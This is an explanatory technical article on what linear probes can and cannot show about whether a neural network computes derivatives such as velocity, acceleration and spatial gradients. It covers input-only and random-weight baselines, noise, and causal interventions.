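# When a linear probe finds a derivative in a neural network: testing whether the network computes and uses it

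## Linear probes, derivatives and four different claims about a network

A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts some quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers use it to test whether the network carries that quantity in a simple form. Suppose a network has learned to predict where a moving ball will be one time step from now, given the ball's recent positions. It never receives the ball's velocity. A researcher records the numbers in a middle layer, fits a linear probe for velocity, and gets an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. The researcher concludes that the network computes velocity.

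The network may compute velocity, but "computes velocity" can mean several different things, and a probe score of 0.99 supports only the weakest of them. Published work comes close to inferring that a network computes a quantity because a probe can recover it. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a network that learns the dynamics of a scene from raw pixels, reports which physical quantities a probe can recover from the network's internal states, and calls this "a first measure of physical understanding". The word "first" rightly limits the claim, but readers can easily overlook it.

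### What a probe measures

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights set during training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes the new list on. A layer's activation (or hidden state), written h, is the list of numbers it holds while the network processes a particular input. A different trajectory of the ball gives a different h, with the same weights.

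A linear probe for velocity has the form

v̂ = w·h + b

where v̂ is the predicted velocity, w is a list of probe weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The researcher runs the network on many trajectories whose velocities are available from elsewhere (a simulator, say), records h each time, and picks the w and b that make the squared errors small. The network stays frozen throughout, so nothing about the fitting changes it. When the target is a category instead of a number, a linear classifier takes the place of the regression.

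R² compares the probe's errors with those of a lazy guesser who always answers with the average velocity v̄:

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure, R², for any feature of a network: 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than the constant guess. Suppose four balls move at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second. Guessing the average, 2.5, for every ball gives squared errors that add up to 5. If the probe answers 1.1, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.9, its squared errors add up to 0.04, so R² = 1 − 0.04/5 = 0.992. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error is a tenth of the target's standard deviation. R² can fall below 0 on data the probe wasn't trained on. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a simulated robot finger pushing objects. A probe for the objects' stiffness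 scored −0.03 on a network that received only visual input.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two groups that in 2015 trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image recognition and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe for the object's category was wrong 99% of the time on raw pixels and 31% of the time near the last layer.

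A layer can't hold any information about the image that the input lacked, so Alain and Bengio explain that result by saying that later layers put the information into a more convenient form. They compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture helps a person who needs to run away. Similarly, a linear probe measures how easily the ball's velocity can be worked out from h, but anyone who can work it out from h could also have worked it out from the input, perhaps with more effort.

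Early users of probes often claimed more than this. Belinkov describes a common assumption that the network uses the features a linear probe picks out, and explains why a probe's success doesn't justify it. The probe is trained separately from the network, and its score is calculated without reference to the network's own task.

### Three kinds of derivative

A derivative quantity is the rate of change of another quantity. Probing studies and arguments about them can involve at least three kinds, so it helps to know which kind is meant.

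Velocity and acceleration are rates of change over time. Here they describe the thing being observed, and the network's input is a series of observations of it. A common estimate of velocity is the finite difference, which is the latest position minus the previous one, divided by the time step. This estimate is already a linear function of the input, so an R² of 0.99 from a linear probe is much less surprising than it may seem.

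A spatial derivative describes how a field changes from place to place at a single moment. If a network receives the temperature at a hundred points along a metal bar, the spatial derivative at each point is how many degrees the temperature rises per centimetre there. A researcher can probe for it the same way as for velocity, with a separate target value for each point.

The slope of a learned function, by contrast, is a property of the network rather than the data. Usually called the input gradient, it is how much the output changes per unit of change in one input, for a very small change. Anyone with a copy of the network can approximate it from outside: run the network at x and at x + 0.001, subtract the first output from the second, and divide by 0.001. Software normally computes the exact value by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*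 (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains that integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each input contributed to an output, also averages the differences between pairs of such runs.

So a network with smooth layers always has an input gradient, whatever it represents inside. A network that has accurately learned the sine function will normally have a slope close to the cosine, but that slope is a property of its output curve and doesn't show that any activation varies with the cosine. In the ball example, the slopes don't depend on the velocity at all. For a ball at constant velocity, the correct prediction is twice the latest position minus the previous one, so the slopes with respect to those positions are 2 and −1, whatever the ball's speed.

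### Four claims

Back to the researcher with the 0.99. Here are four things that "the network computes velocity" might mean, from the easiest to support to the hardest:

1. Velocity is decodable: a linear probe recovers it from the activations.
2. Training made velocity more readable than it was in the input, or in the same network with random weights.
3. The network uses velocity: changing it inside the network changes the output in the way velocity should.
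4. Identified parts of the network compute velocity by a method that someone can state.

If velocity is decodable, a probe fitted on some trajectories will also score well on new ones. A score near 0 on the new trajectories refutes the claim only for the kind of probe tried, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a quantity is absent. Shi and colleagues give a simple example in which two independent features are each either 0 or 1, and a layer stores only their difference. The best linear probe for the first feature gets an R² of exactly 0.5, however rare the features are. A nonlinear decoder that keeps the difference when it is positive, and otherwise answers 0, is wrong only when both features are 1. If each feature is 1 a tenth of the time, that decoder's R² is about 0.89.

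If the claim about training is true, the probe on the trained network should beat both the same regression on the raw input and the same probe on an untrained copy. If either baseline scores just as well, that is evidence against the corresponding part of the claim. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, include the first comparison in their definition of a learned "world model", roughly an internal representation of the state of the world. They count a world model as learned only if no function of the input, from the same simple class as the probe, gives the same answer. They call this condition surprisingly important in practice, because simple counts of which words appear near which others already contain a rough linear model of things like countries and their capitals. A network that takes such counts as input therefore doesn't qualify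 as having learned that model. In the simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), randomly initialised networks reached an R² of about 1 once they were roughly 100 units wide.

Testing whether a network uses a derivative requires an intervention, which Geiger and colleagues define as setting chosen variables to chosen values while leaving the equations for all the others unchanged. In a network, the researcher overwrites part of an activation during a run, lets the later layers run as usual, and looks at the output. If the time step is 0.1 seconds and the network uses velocity in the ordinary way, raising the internal velocity from 1 to 2 metres per second should move the predicted position 0.1 metres further along. If the prediction doesn't change, or moves the wrong way, the network isn't using what the researcher overwrote, or at least isn't using it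 as a velocity.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains why better probing can't replace this step. It uses a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The rungs, from bottom to top, are associations (does A go with B?), interventions (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this very case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung isn't enough to support claims on the next. In the paper's running example, a language model refuses some requests. A good probe for refusal supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal, which is the same kind of claim as the ball researcher's conclusion.

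### A perfect probe on a part that does nothing

Geiger and colleagues have a network that makes the gap between decodable and used about as plain as it can be. They chose its weights by hand. It takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, call them i, j and k, and returns their sum. In between sits one layer with three units:

h₁ = i + j
h₂ = i + j + k
h₃ = k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is h₂. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden layer holds (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6.

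A linear probe for i + j only has to copy h₁, so its R² is exactly 1 on any varied set of inputs. But the output weight on h₁ is zero, so this partial sum has no effect on the output. If we overwrite the 3 in h₁ with a 9 or a million, the network still returns 6.

A small change makes their example a stronger case against the probe. If the hidden layer stays the same and the output weights become 1, 0 and 1, the output is h₁ + h₃, which is again i + j + k.

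| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| R² of a probe for i + j | 1 | 1 |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Output after setting h₁ to 9 | 6 | 12 |

The two networks have the same activations and the same outputs on every input. It follows that every probe gets the same score on both, and that no amount of testing them on ordinary inputs will separate them. The intervention does it in one step. (The 9 is the value of h₁ for the input (4, 5, 6). Swapping in a value from another input like this is an interchange intervention, and a network that adds the first two numbers and then the third has to answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.)

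In the original network, i + j also equals h₂ − h₃, so a second probe, with weights 0, 1 and −1, fits as perfectly as the one that copies h₁. The second probe, unlike the first, draws on a unit that feeds the output. A researcher therefore can't tell from a perfect R² which part of the layer they have found, and an intervention that fails on one copy of a quantity doesn't show whether the network uses another.

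The ball example works the same way. Let h₁ be the latest position minus the one before (velocity times the time step), let h₂ be twice the latest position, minus the one before, and let h₃ be the latest position. With output weights 0, 1 and 0, the network perfectly predicts the next position of a ball moving at constant velocity. A probe can read velocity from h₁ with an R² of 1, even though h₁ plays no part in the prediction.

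Ordinary training can also produce a network that encodes a quantity its output doesn't use, without anyone adding dead units on purpose. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a small network that learned to predict the next state of a pendulum. A probe recovers the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00, yet interchange interventions on the energy direction moved the next-state prediction with a slope of 0.0000. Fitting a new output to the same frozen features, to predict how far the pendulum swings before turning back, raised the slope to 0.0891, about 25 times the figure for a random direction. The hidden layer was identical in both cases, and only what came after it changed. Energy isn't a derivative, but the same reasoning applies to derivatives.

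A network can also use a quantity that a linear probe can hardly find. Tan and colleagues gave their simulated objects different amounts of drag, which sets how quickly a gliding object slows down. In one of their networks, a linear probe recovered drag with an R² of only 0.12 from stretches of motion with contact. It did much better on free glides, but still fell well short of an estimator trained directly on the observations. Even so, the network's forecasts of a glide shortened with drag at 1.04 times the true rate. Another network gave almost perfect readings of drag on the same glides, but forecast that objects with more drag would travel further. These tests compared forecasts with the true drag and didn't edit activations, so they don't show which internal part is responsible. They do show that meeting a later one of the four claims doesn't always imply meeting the earlier ones, even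 though each claim requires more evidence than the one before.

The word "represents" can mislead because papers use it differently. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, apply it to information that can merely be decoded, and treat whether the network uses that information as a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter test from earlier philosophical work. Under this test, an activation pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and inserting a false value there predictably makes the network err. The original addition network represents i + j in h₁ by Hu and colleagues' usage, but not by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's.

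### What makes an explanation mechanistic

If changing the network's internal representation of velocity shifts the predicted position by the right amount, the researcher has good evidence that the network uses velocity, but still doesn't know how the network obtains it. Explaining this is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. They think probes should be used only to suggest which parts to look at.

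Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation of this kind. It must concern the network itself, not the larger software system around it, and refer to things that are really in the network, not convenient fictions. It must also go step by step from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps, and evidence must be able to prove it wrong. They also distinguish fitting a network's behaviour from matching its inner steps. "Add the first two numbers, then add the third" gives the right output for both of the addition networks above, but it matches the inner steps of only the altered one.

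For the ball, a mechanistic explanation would name the units that take in the latest position and the one before it, show that their weights for the two positions have opposite signs, and name the later units that add the result to the current position. This explanation predicts much more than the claim that the network uses velocity. For example, cutting the path from the earlier position should ruin the velocity reading. If the reading survives, the explanation is wrong.

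Knowing how much a part matters does not establish what it computes. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second hand-built network, which adds four numbers. For the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Integrated gradients gives both units a score of 7 because each contributes 7 to the total of 14, even though they add different inputs. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. They recommend stating the operation a part is thought to perform, then looking for an intervention whose predicted result differs between rival accounts.

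A network could compute acceleration in at least two ways. It could compute velocity at two successive moments and subtract the earlier from the later, or it could combine three positions in a single step (the latest, minus twice the one before, plus the one before that) without computing velocity. Both methods give the same number up to a constant factor, so a probe for acceleration would score the same on either. Interfering with velocity should disrupt the acceleration reading only if the network uses the first method. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that, in networks trained on video, acceleration becomes decodable at the same stage as velocity, with no explicit velocity state in between.

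The textbook method is often a poor guess at how a network computes something. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that had learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock). The network used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding the numbers and carrying, as a person would, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

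## How much of a derivative the input already gives away

If a network's input includes a ball's last two positions, a linear probe can get the ball's velocity by simple subtraction. So before concluding that the network computes velocity, it makes sense to work out what the probe would score if the network had learned nothing in training. For velocity and acceleration, this usually takes a page of algebra, and the score is often uncomfortably close to 1.

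### Why random weights are good enough

Write the last n samples as a list, x = (x_t, x_{t−1}, …), and call it the window. If the samples are Δ seconds apart, the finite difference is

(x_t − x_{t−1})/Δ = d·x, where d = (1/Δ, −1/Δ, 0, …, 0)

The weights in d are the same for every trajectory. The formula for acceleration also has fixed weights, which are 1, −2 and 1, each divided by Δ². More accurate formulas use more samples, but their weights are fixed too.

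Now suppose a layer computes h = Wx, where W has one row for each unit and one column for each sample. Suppose also that W has full column rank, which means that two different windows never produce the same h. Then a linear probe on h recovers the finite difference exactly. To prove it, note that full column rank makes the square matrix WᵀW invertible, so we can choose the probe weights

p = W(WᵀW)⁻¹d

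and then p·h = dᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀWx = d·x.

Nothing in the proof depends on where W came from. If someone fills W with random draws from a bell curve, and the layer has at least as many units as the window has samples, W has full column rank with probability 1. Take a layer of two units with arbitrary weights:

h₁ = x_t + 2x_{t−1}
h₂ = 3x_t − x_{t−1}

The probe can recover x_t − x_{t−1} as (3h₂ − 2h₁)/7, even though neither unit computes a difference. For example, when x_t = 5 and x_{t−1} = 3, the units have values h₁ = 11 and h₂ = 12, and the probe outputs (36 − 22)/7 = 2.

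The probe doesn't need fitting if W is known. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) has a derivation of this kind for language models. In it, a linear encoder packs several items into one activation, and inverting the encoder gives the weights of a linear probe for any one item.

The same algebra applies to any two quantities that linear probes can read from one activation. If w₁·h + b₁ equals one quantity and w₂·h + b₂ equals another, then a probe with weights αw₁ + βw₂ and bias αb₁ + βb₂ recovers α times the first plus β times the second. So if two positions are exactly decodable from the same activation, their difference is too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), linear probes recovered the step between successive numbers in a sequence, with consistently high scores across the layers. That result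 is less surprising if probes at the same position in the text can also recover the two numbers, because a linear probe can then get the step by subtracting one from the other.

### A sine wave, worked by hand

A weight bouncing on a spring has position x = A sin(ωt + φ), where A is the amplitude, ω is the angular frequency in radians per second, and φ is the phase, which sets where in its cycle the weight starts. Its velocity is v = Aω cos(ωt + φ). Suppose every trajectory in the dataset has the same ω and a random phase.

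The previous sample is A sin(ωt + φ − ωΔ). Expanding that with the usual formula for the sine of a difference, and solving for the cosine term, gives

v = ω(x_t cos ωΔ − x_{t−1}) / sin ωΔ

This formula is exact for any sample spacing Δ, unless sin ωΔ = 0. With ω = 1 and Δ = 0.1, its weights are 9.97 and −10.02, very close to the plain finite difference's weights of 10 and −10.

With only one sample, a linear probe for velocity scores 0, because position and velocity are uncorrelated over random phases. A nonlinear probe wouldn't help if all the trajectories share one amplitude, since at any given position the weight is equally likely to be going up or down. But acceleration is −ω²x, so a linear probe for acceleration scores 1 on the same sample. The input alone would therefore explain why a researcher found acceleration perfectly decodable and velocity not decodable at all.

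The fixed frequency matters a great deal here. Suppose half the trajectories have ω = 1 and half have ω = 2, with equal amplitudes. The right multiplier for acceleration is then −1 for the first half and −4 for the second. The best single multiplier is −2.5, and R² falls from 1 to 0.74. Velocity estimated from two samples suffers much less when the samples are close together. At Δ = 0.1, the correct weights are almost the same for both frequencies, and the best regression still has an R² of 0.998. At Δ = 1, the correct weights on x_t have opposite signs for the two frequencies, and R² drops to 0.71.

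More samples fix this problem. Each frequency imposes two conditions on the weights (one for the sine part, one for the cosine part), so four noise-free samples are enough for two frequencies. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this count. It trained a single-layer transformer to predict the motion of two masses joined by springs, a system with natural frequencies of about 4.1 and 9.5 Hz. When the network received only the first mass's position, its predictions showed both frequencies with four past samples but not with three.

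### Noise, and the best linear filter

Real measurements contain noise, and subtraction amplifies it. Take A = ω = 1 and Δ = 0.1, and add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each sample. The target is still the true velocity, whose variance is 1/2.

The plain difference carries the noise of two samples, divided by Δ, so its noise variance is 2σ²/Δ². With σ = 0.01 this is 0.02, or 4% of the velocity's variance. The difference also measures the velocity half a step ago, which adds an error of 0.25% and brings R² to 0.958. With σ = 0.05 the noise variance is 0.5, as large as the velocity's variance, and the plain difference does no better than guessing the mean.

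A fitted regression can do better by shrinking its weights. For two samples its score is

R² = (1 + q) sin²Δ / ((1 + q)² − cos²Δ), with q = 2σ²

which comes to 0.962 for the smaller noise and 0.501 for the larger. In the noisier case the best weights are about 5 and −5, half those of the finite difference. And nothing confines the regression to two samples:

| Noise per sample (σ) | Plain difference | Best 2-sample regression | Best 5-sample regression | Best 10-sample regression |
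|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| 0.05 | −0.003 | 0.501 | 0.954 | 0.995 |

In the bottom row, where the data are noisy, a regression on ten samples scores 0.995. A researcher who compared a probe score of 0.9 only with the plain difference would wrongly conclude that the network had done something impressive.

So the right benchmark is the best linear filter on the same inputs, meaning the weighted sum of the inputs with the smallest squared error. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and c the list of covariances between each input and the target y. The best weights are C⁻¹c (plus a constant to match the averages), and

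R² = cᵀC⁻¹c / Var(y)

Researchers in reservoir computing, where a fixed dynamical system processes the input and training adjusts only a final linear readout, use essentially this formula to score memory. *Deep Time-Delay Reservoir Computing* (2020) regresses a past input, or some function of past inputs, on the system's internal state.

No linear layer can raise a linear probe's score above this benchmark, because p·(Wx) equals (Wᵀp)·x, which is also a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs and target are jointly Gaussian, no nonlinear network can beat the benchmark either. A score above the benchmark shows that something nonlinear between the input and the probe made the derivative easier to read, but training may not be responsible, since random nonlinear layers can do this too.

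The best weights depend on the data, so there is no single correct differentiator to compare a network with. *On reconstructing high derivatives of noisy time-series with confidence intervals* (Alamir, 2025) therefore fits a separate matrix for each combination of 21 bandwidths (how fast the signal may vary) and 21 noise levels. Each matrix is fitted by ridge regression on random mixtures of sine waves, with noisy samples as inputs and exact derivatives as targets. Exact targets matter because a regression fitted to finite differences of the same noisy samples would reproduce those differences perfectly, including the noise.

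For acceleration, the choice of benchmark matters even more. With σ = 0.01, the textbook second difference has a noise variance of 6σ²/Δ⁴ = 6, twelve times the variance of the acceleration, so its R² is about −11. (A fixed formula, unlike a fitted regression, can do far worse than predicting the mean.) But acceleration on this dataset equals −x, so multiplying the latest noisy sample by −1 gives an R² of 0.9998. A probe could therefore beat the second difference by about 12 in R² even if the network only retained its latest input.

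The same arithmetic applies to a probe's errors, so the rule about linear combinations needs care when decoding is imperfect. Suppose probes recover each of two successive positions with an R² of 0.99, and their errors are independent. The best combination of the two readings recovers velocity with an R² of only about 0.33. Recovering velocity with an R² of 0.99 would require an R² of about 0.99995 for each position. If the errors are similar from one sample to the next, they mostly cancel, and the combination recovers velocity much more accurately.

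Linear probes can recover states much better than changes. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports results from linear probes on a pretrained encoder, Wan2.2 VAE, for scenes of a simulated robot. The probes scored 0.972 for the static properties of objects and 0.610 for the dynamic ones. One possible cause of the gap is that calculating a change from states amplifies the errors in them.

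### What real layers keep

The proof assumed a linear layer that loses no information. Most layers apply a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The original value z can still be recovered exactly if two units have opposite weights, because one holds ReLU(z), the other holds ReLU(−z), and subtracting the second from the first gives z.

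Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of their input the layers of trained image classifiers keep. They fitted a linear decoder from each layer's output back to the patch of input that the layer had read. In ResNet-50, the decoder's R² was about 1 at every depth for layers that expand the number of channels. Layers with larger filters usually have fewer outputs than inputs, and in seven of the nine ImageNet classifiers their R² fell from about 1 at the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. In 10 of 13 networks, random weights preserved slightly more of the input than the trained ones, on average over the layers.

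Counting units and inputs isn't quite enough to predict the result, because inputs often vary in fewer directions than they have numbers. Four layers of ResNet-50 each map 1,152 inputs to 128 outputs, but their scores range from 0.38 to 0.85. Spiridonov and colleagues found that the layer with the highest score also had inputs that varied in the fewest directions. The sine wave is an extreme case, because ten noise-free samples at one known frequency vary in only two directions, one for the sine part and one for the cosine part. A layer with two random units therefore almost always keeps all the information in the samples.

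But reconstruction scores like these can be almost perfect even when a layer has lost nearly all information about velocity, because over a short window most of the variance comes from the average position and very little from the change. In the noise-free sine example with Δ = 0.1, the difference between two successive samples accounts for only 0.25% of the window's variance. If a layer kept only their average and discarded their difference, a decoder could still reconstruct the window with an R² of 0.9975, while a linear probe for velocity would score 0.0025.

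In a transformer, each position in the sequence usually starts with only its own sample. Attention brings in samples from other positions as a weighted average. The weights in one attention head are positive and add up to 1, so the head can average samples but can't subtract one from another. Duthé and colleagues show this with a single mass on a spring, whose next position is a fixed combination of its last two. They trained a network consisting of one attention head and an output weight. With a stiff spring, both coefficients in the combination were negative, and a negative output weight was enough to reproduce the motion. With a softer spring, the coefficients had opposite signs, and the network failed. A network with two heads succeeded because it could give them output weights of opposite signs.

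Velocity can be decodable after a single head in an ordinary transformer, because the transformer also carries each position's own content past the attention step. Duthé and colleagues had switched that path off to isolate the head. Suppose the last position holds the latest sample in one direction of its activation and the average of the last two samples in another. A probe with weights 2 and −2 then returns x_t − x_{t−1}. The probe does the subtraction in this case, but the R² doesn't show whether it happened in the probe or the network.

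Recurrent networks receive one sample at a time, so the window exists only in their memory. If the memory is a linear function of past inputs, the proof applies with that function as W. The memory's size limits what it can hold. *Deep Time-Delay Reservoir Computing* explains that the memory scores for all independent functions of past inputs can't add up to more than the number of values the readout receives. A memory of two numbers can hold the last two samples perfectly, but then it has no room for anything else.

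### Energy, speed and curvature are different

All of this relies on the derivative being a weighted sum of the inputs, but many quantities built from derivatives are not. Kinetic energy depends on the square of velocity. The angular momentum of a particle moving in a plane (per unit of mass) is xv_y − yv_x, which multiplies positions by velocities. The curvature of its path is (v_x a_y − v_y a_x)/speed³, where a is acceleration.

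A linear probe can fail completely on these quantities when the data are symmetric. Reversing a ball's velocity leaves its speed unchanged, but flips the sign of the velocity's contribution to a linear probe's prediction. If the dataset contains every velocity as often as its reverse, the probe does best by ignoring velocity and predicting the average speed, which gives an R² of 0. The same holds for energy, angular momentum and curvature whenever the data are symmetric and reversing the sign of all the inputs leaves the quantity unchanged.

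The pendulum networks in *The Objective Decides* fit this. The pendulum's energy is ½ω² − g cos θ, where θ is now its angle, ω its angular velocity and g the strength of gravity. One version of the network had a bottleneck layer of two numbers, which stored the pendulum's state. A linear probe for energy on that layer scored about 0.003, although the state determines the energy exactly. Another network was trained to predict the next state of a vibrating string described by 32 numbers, and an energy probe on it scored only 0.13. The string's next state is a linear function of its current one, so the network could predict it without squaring anything, as computing energy requires. A probe for total momentum, which is just a sum of velocities, scored 0.99.

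A linear probe can still predict a nonlinear quantity well when the data covers a narrow range, because a curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For example, if velocities are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres per second, a linear probe given the velocity predicts its square with an R² of 0.993.

Nonlinear layers can also supply the missing squares without any training. Take a layer with three units that square their input:

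h₁ = x_t²
h₂ = x_{t−1}²
h₃ = (x_t + x_{t−1})²

Then 2h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ = (x_t − x_{t−1})², so a linear probe can recover the squared finite difference exactly, though no unit computes a difference. This works with random weights too. The square of any weighted sum of n samples is a weighted sum of their n(n + 1)/2 squares and products, so n(n + 1)/2 random squaring units are almost always enough to recover all of these terms. For a ten-sample window that is 55 units, which is small for a modern network. A linear layer of any width could not create these terms from the raw samples. *A hidden bottleneck in classical and quantum linear reservoir computing* (2026) explains that a linear system can pass on nonlinear features that an earlier step created, but can't create new ones.

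Layers with more common nonlinear functions only approximate squares and products, and need more units as the formula gets more complicated. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) worked out how many units a random layer with n inputs needs when n is large and the readout has unlimited training data. With clearly more than n units but clearly fewer than n², the readout fits only the linear part of a target. Squares and products need clearly more than n² units, and cubic terms clearly more than n³. Even with infinitely many units, the readout can't fit products if it has clearly fewer than n² training examples. These results describe growth rates for large n, so they are only a rough guide for a ten-sample window. Ratios such as curvature aren't polynomials, and are especially hard to approximate when the denominator can come close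 to 0.

A good energy or curvature score is therefore stronger evidence that a trained network computes the quantity than a good velocity score is, but untrained networks can also score above zero on such quantities. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a linear probe recovered the logarithm of enstrophy, a measure of squared local rotation, from an untrained fluid-flow network with an R² of 0.727, compared with 0.973 for the best trained network.

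### When velocity is itself an input

Sometimes the derivative is itself an input. The pendulum network in *The Objective Decides* receives both the angle and the angular velocity, so a probe that recovered angular velocity from its hidden layer would show only that the network had preserved an input. Angular acceleration is nearly as easy to predict from the input here. It equals −g sin θ, and for angles spread evenly within one radian of vertical (about 57 degrees), a straight line in θ predicts it with an R² of 0.998. For angles spread over the full circle, the R² is 0.61.

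Velocity can also enter through the training target. Biswas and Yadav (2026), in *A Physics-Informed U-Net-LSTM Network for Nonlinear Structural Response Under Seismic Excitation*, trained a network to predict how buildings move in earthquakes. The network receives ground acceleration and outputs displacement, velocity and restoring force. During training, a fixed finite-difference module differentiates those outputs so the loss can penalise violations of the equation of motion. A probe that found velocity near the output of this network would only be recovering a quantity the network was trained to produce.

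A linear regression can sometimes recover velocity exactly from raw video, even though pixels aren't positions. For example, the horizontal position of a bright ball on a black background is the average column number of the bright pixels, weighted by brightness. If the ball's total brightness never changes, that average is a fixed weighted sum of pixel values, so the ball's horizontal velocity is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels in two frames. This no longer holds when the light changes, objects hide one another, or there are several similar balls, so a high velocity score is least informative on the simplest test videos.

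### Derivatives across space

For a field such as temperature along a bar, the samples come from neighbouring points instead of successive moments. If the temperatures at three points one centimetre apart are 20.0, 20.3 and 21.0 degrees, the usual estimate of the slope at the middle point is (21.0 − 20.0)/2 = 0.5 degrees per centimetre. The weights −1/2, 0 and 1/2 form a stencil, a fixed pattern that slides along the grid. A more accurate stencil uses five points, with weights 1/12, −2/3, 0, 2/3 and −1/12. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every location, so they can implement a stencil directly. A probe can also build a stencil from random filters, provided they preserve the neighbouring values.

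Spatial derivatives are, if anything, easier to recover from the input than derivatives over time, because a point in the middle of a grid has neighbours on both sides. The latest moment of a time series has no later sample, which is why the plain difference lagged by half a step. For a sine wave of a single wavelength, the three-point stencil gives the exact slope except for a slight error in scale. A fitted probe corrects the scale, so R² is 1.

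Pooling layers, which average neighbouring points, can destroy this information. If a layer replaces each pair of neighbours with their average, a probe can only estimate the difference within a pair from the surrounding pairs. That estimate may be very good for smooth fields, but it won't be for rough ones.

Vorticity, the local rotation of a two-dimensional flow, is the horizontal rate of change of vertical velocity minus the vertical rate of change of horizontal velocity. It's a weighted sum of neighbouring velocities, so a network that receives the velocity field needs little further computation to get it. Enstrophy squares vorticity, so here too the nonlinear quantity takes more computation.

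### Working out the score to expect

Before fitting a probe for a derivative, a researcher can calculate what it should score with no learning at all:

1. List everything that can reach the probed activation: how many samples, how far apart, with how much noise, and whether any of the inputs are already velocities. Include what is constant across the dataset, such as a single frequency.
2. Write the derivative in terms of those inputs. If the same weights work for every trajectory, expect a high score from any layer that preserves the inputs. If the weights change from one trajectory to the next, or the formula contains products, squares or ratios, expect less, and check how curved the formula really is over the range of the data.
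3. Compute cᵀC⁻¹c / Var(y), from formulas if the system is simple and from simulated trajectories if it isn't. Use the noise that the network actually receives.

For the ball from the opening example, the third step has a short answer. Suppose the ball moves at constant velocity, the starting positions vary widely, and the velocities have variance V across trajectories. The best linear filter on n positions then scores

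R² = V / (V + σ²/(Δ²S)), with S = n(n² − 1)/12

Suppose the velocities have a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, and the error in each position has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A linear regression of velocity on the raw positions then has an R² of 0.67 with two positions, 0.976 with five and 0.997 with ten. If the network received five positions, the researcher's 0.99 is higher than any linear layer could have achieved, and needs explaining. If it received ten, the regression would have done better than the probe.

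## Fitting and scoring a probe for a derivative

A probe's score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network: how the researcher obtains target velocities, holds back data for testing, and averages the errors. A mistake in any of these can give a worthless probe an R² of 0.99, and some mistakes make a good probe look bad.

### Where the target comes from

A simulator usually stores velocity, and that stored value is the best target for the probe. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used stored velocities as targets when they probed networks that had learned to control simple simulated machines.

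Recorded data rarely include velocity, so velocity labels usually have to be computed by differentiating noisy positions. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations* (Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) describes probing a network trained on pendulum videos, using velocity labels that came with the dataset. The dataset's makers had estimated the angle from each image, fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve built from cubic pieces) to the angles, and differentiated the curve. Martini and colleagues acknowledge that these labels contain errors.

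*A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods* (Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz, 2025) calls finite differences, the obvious alternative, "one of the worst choices for real data". Finite-difference labels can also make a probe's score meaningless, because the probe can match the noise in them as well as the signal. For the noisy sine wave from earlier, with σ = 0.05, a probe on the last two samples scores 1 against finite-difference labels but −0.003 against the true velocity.

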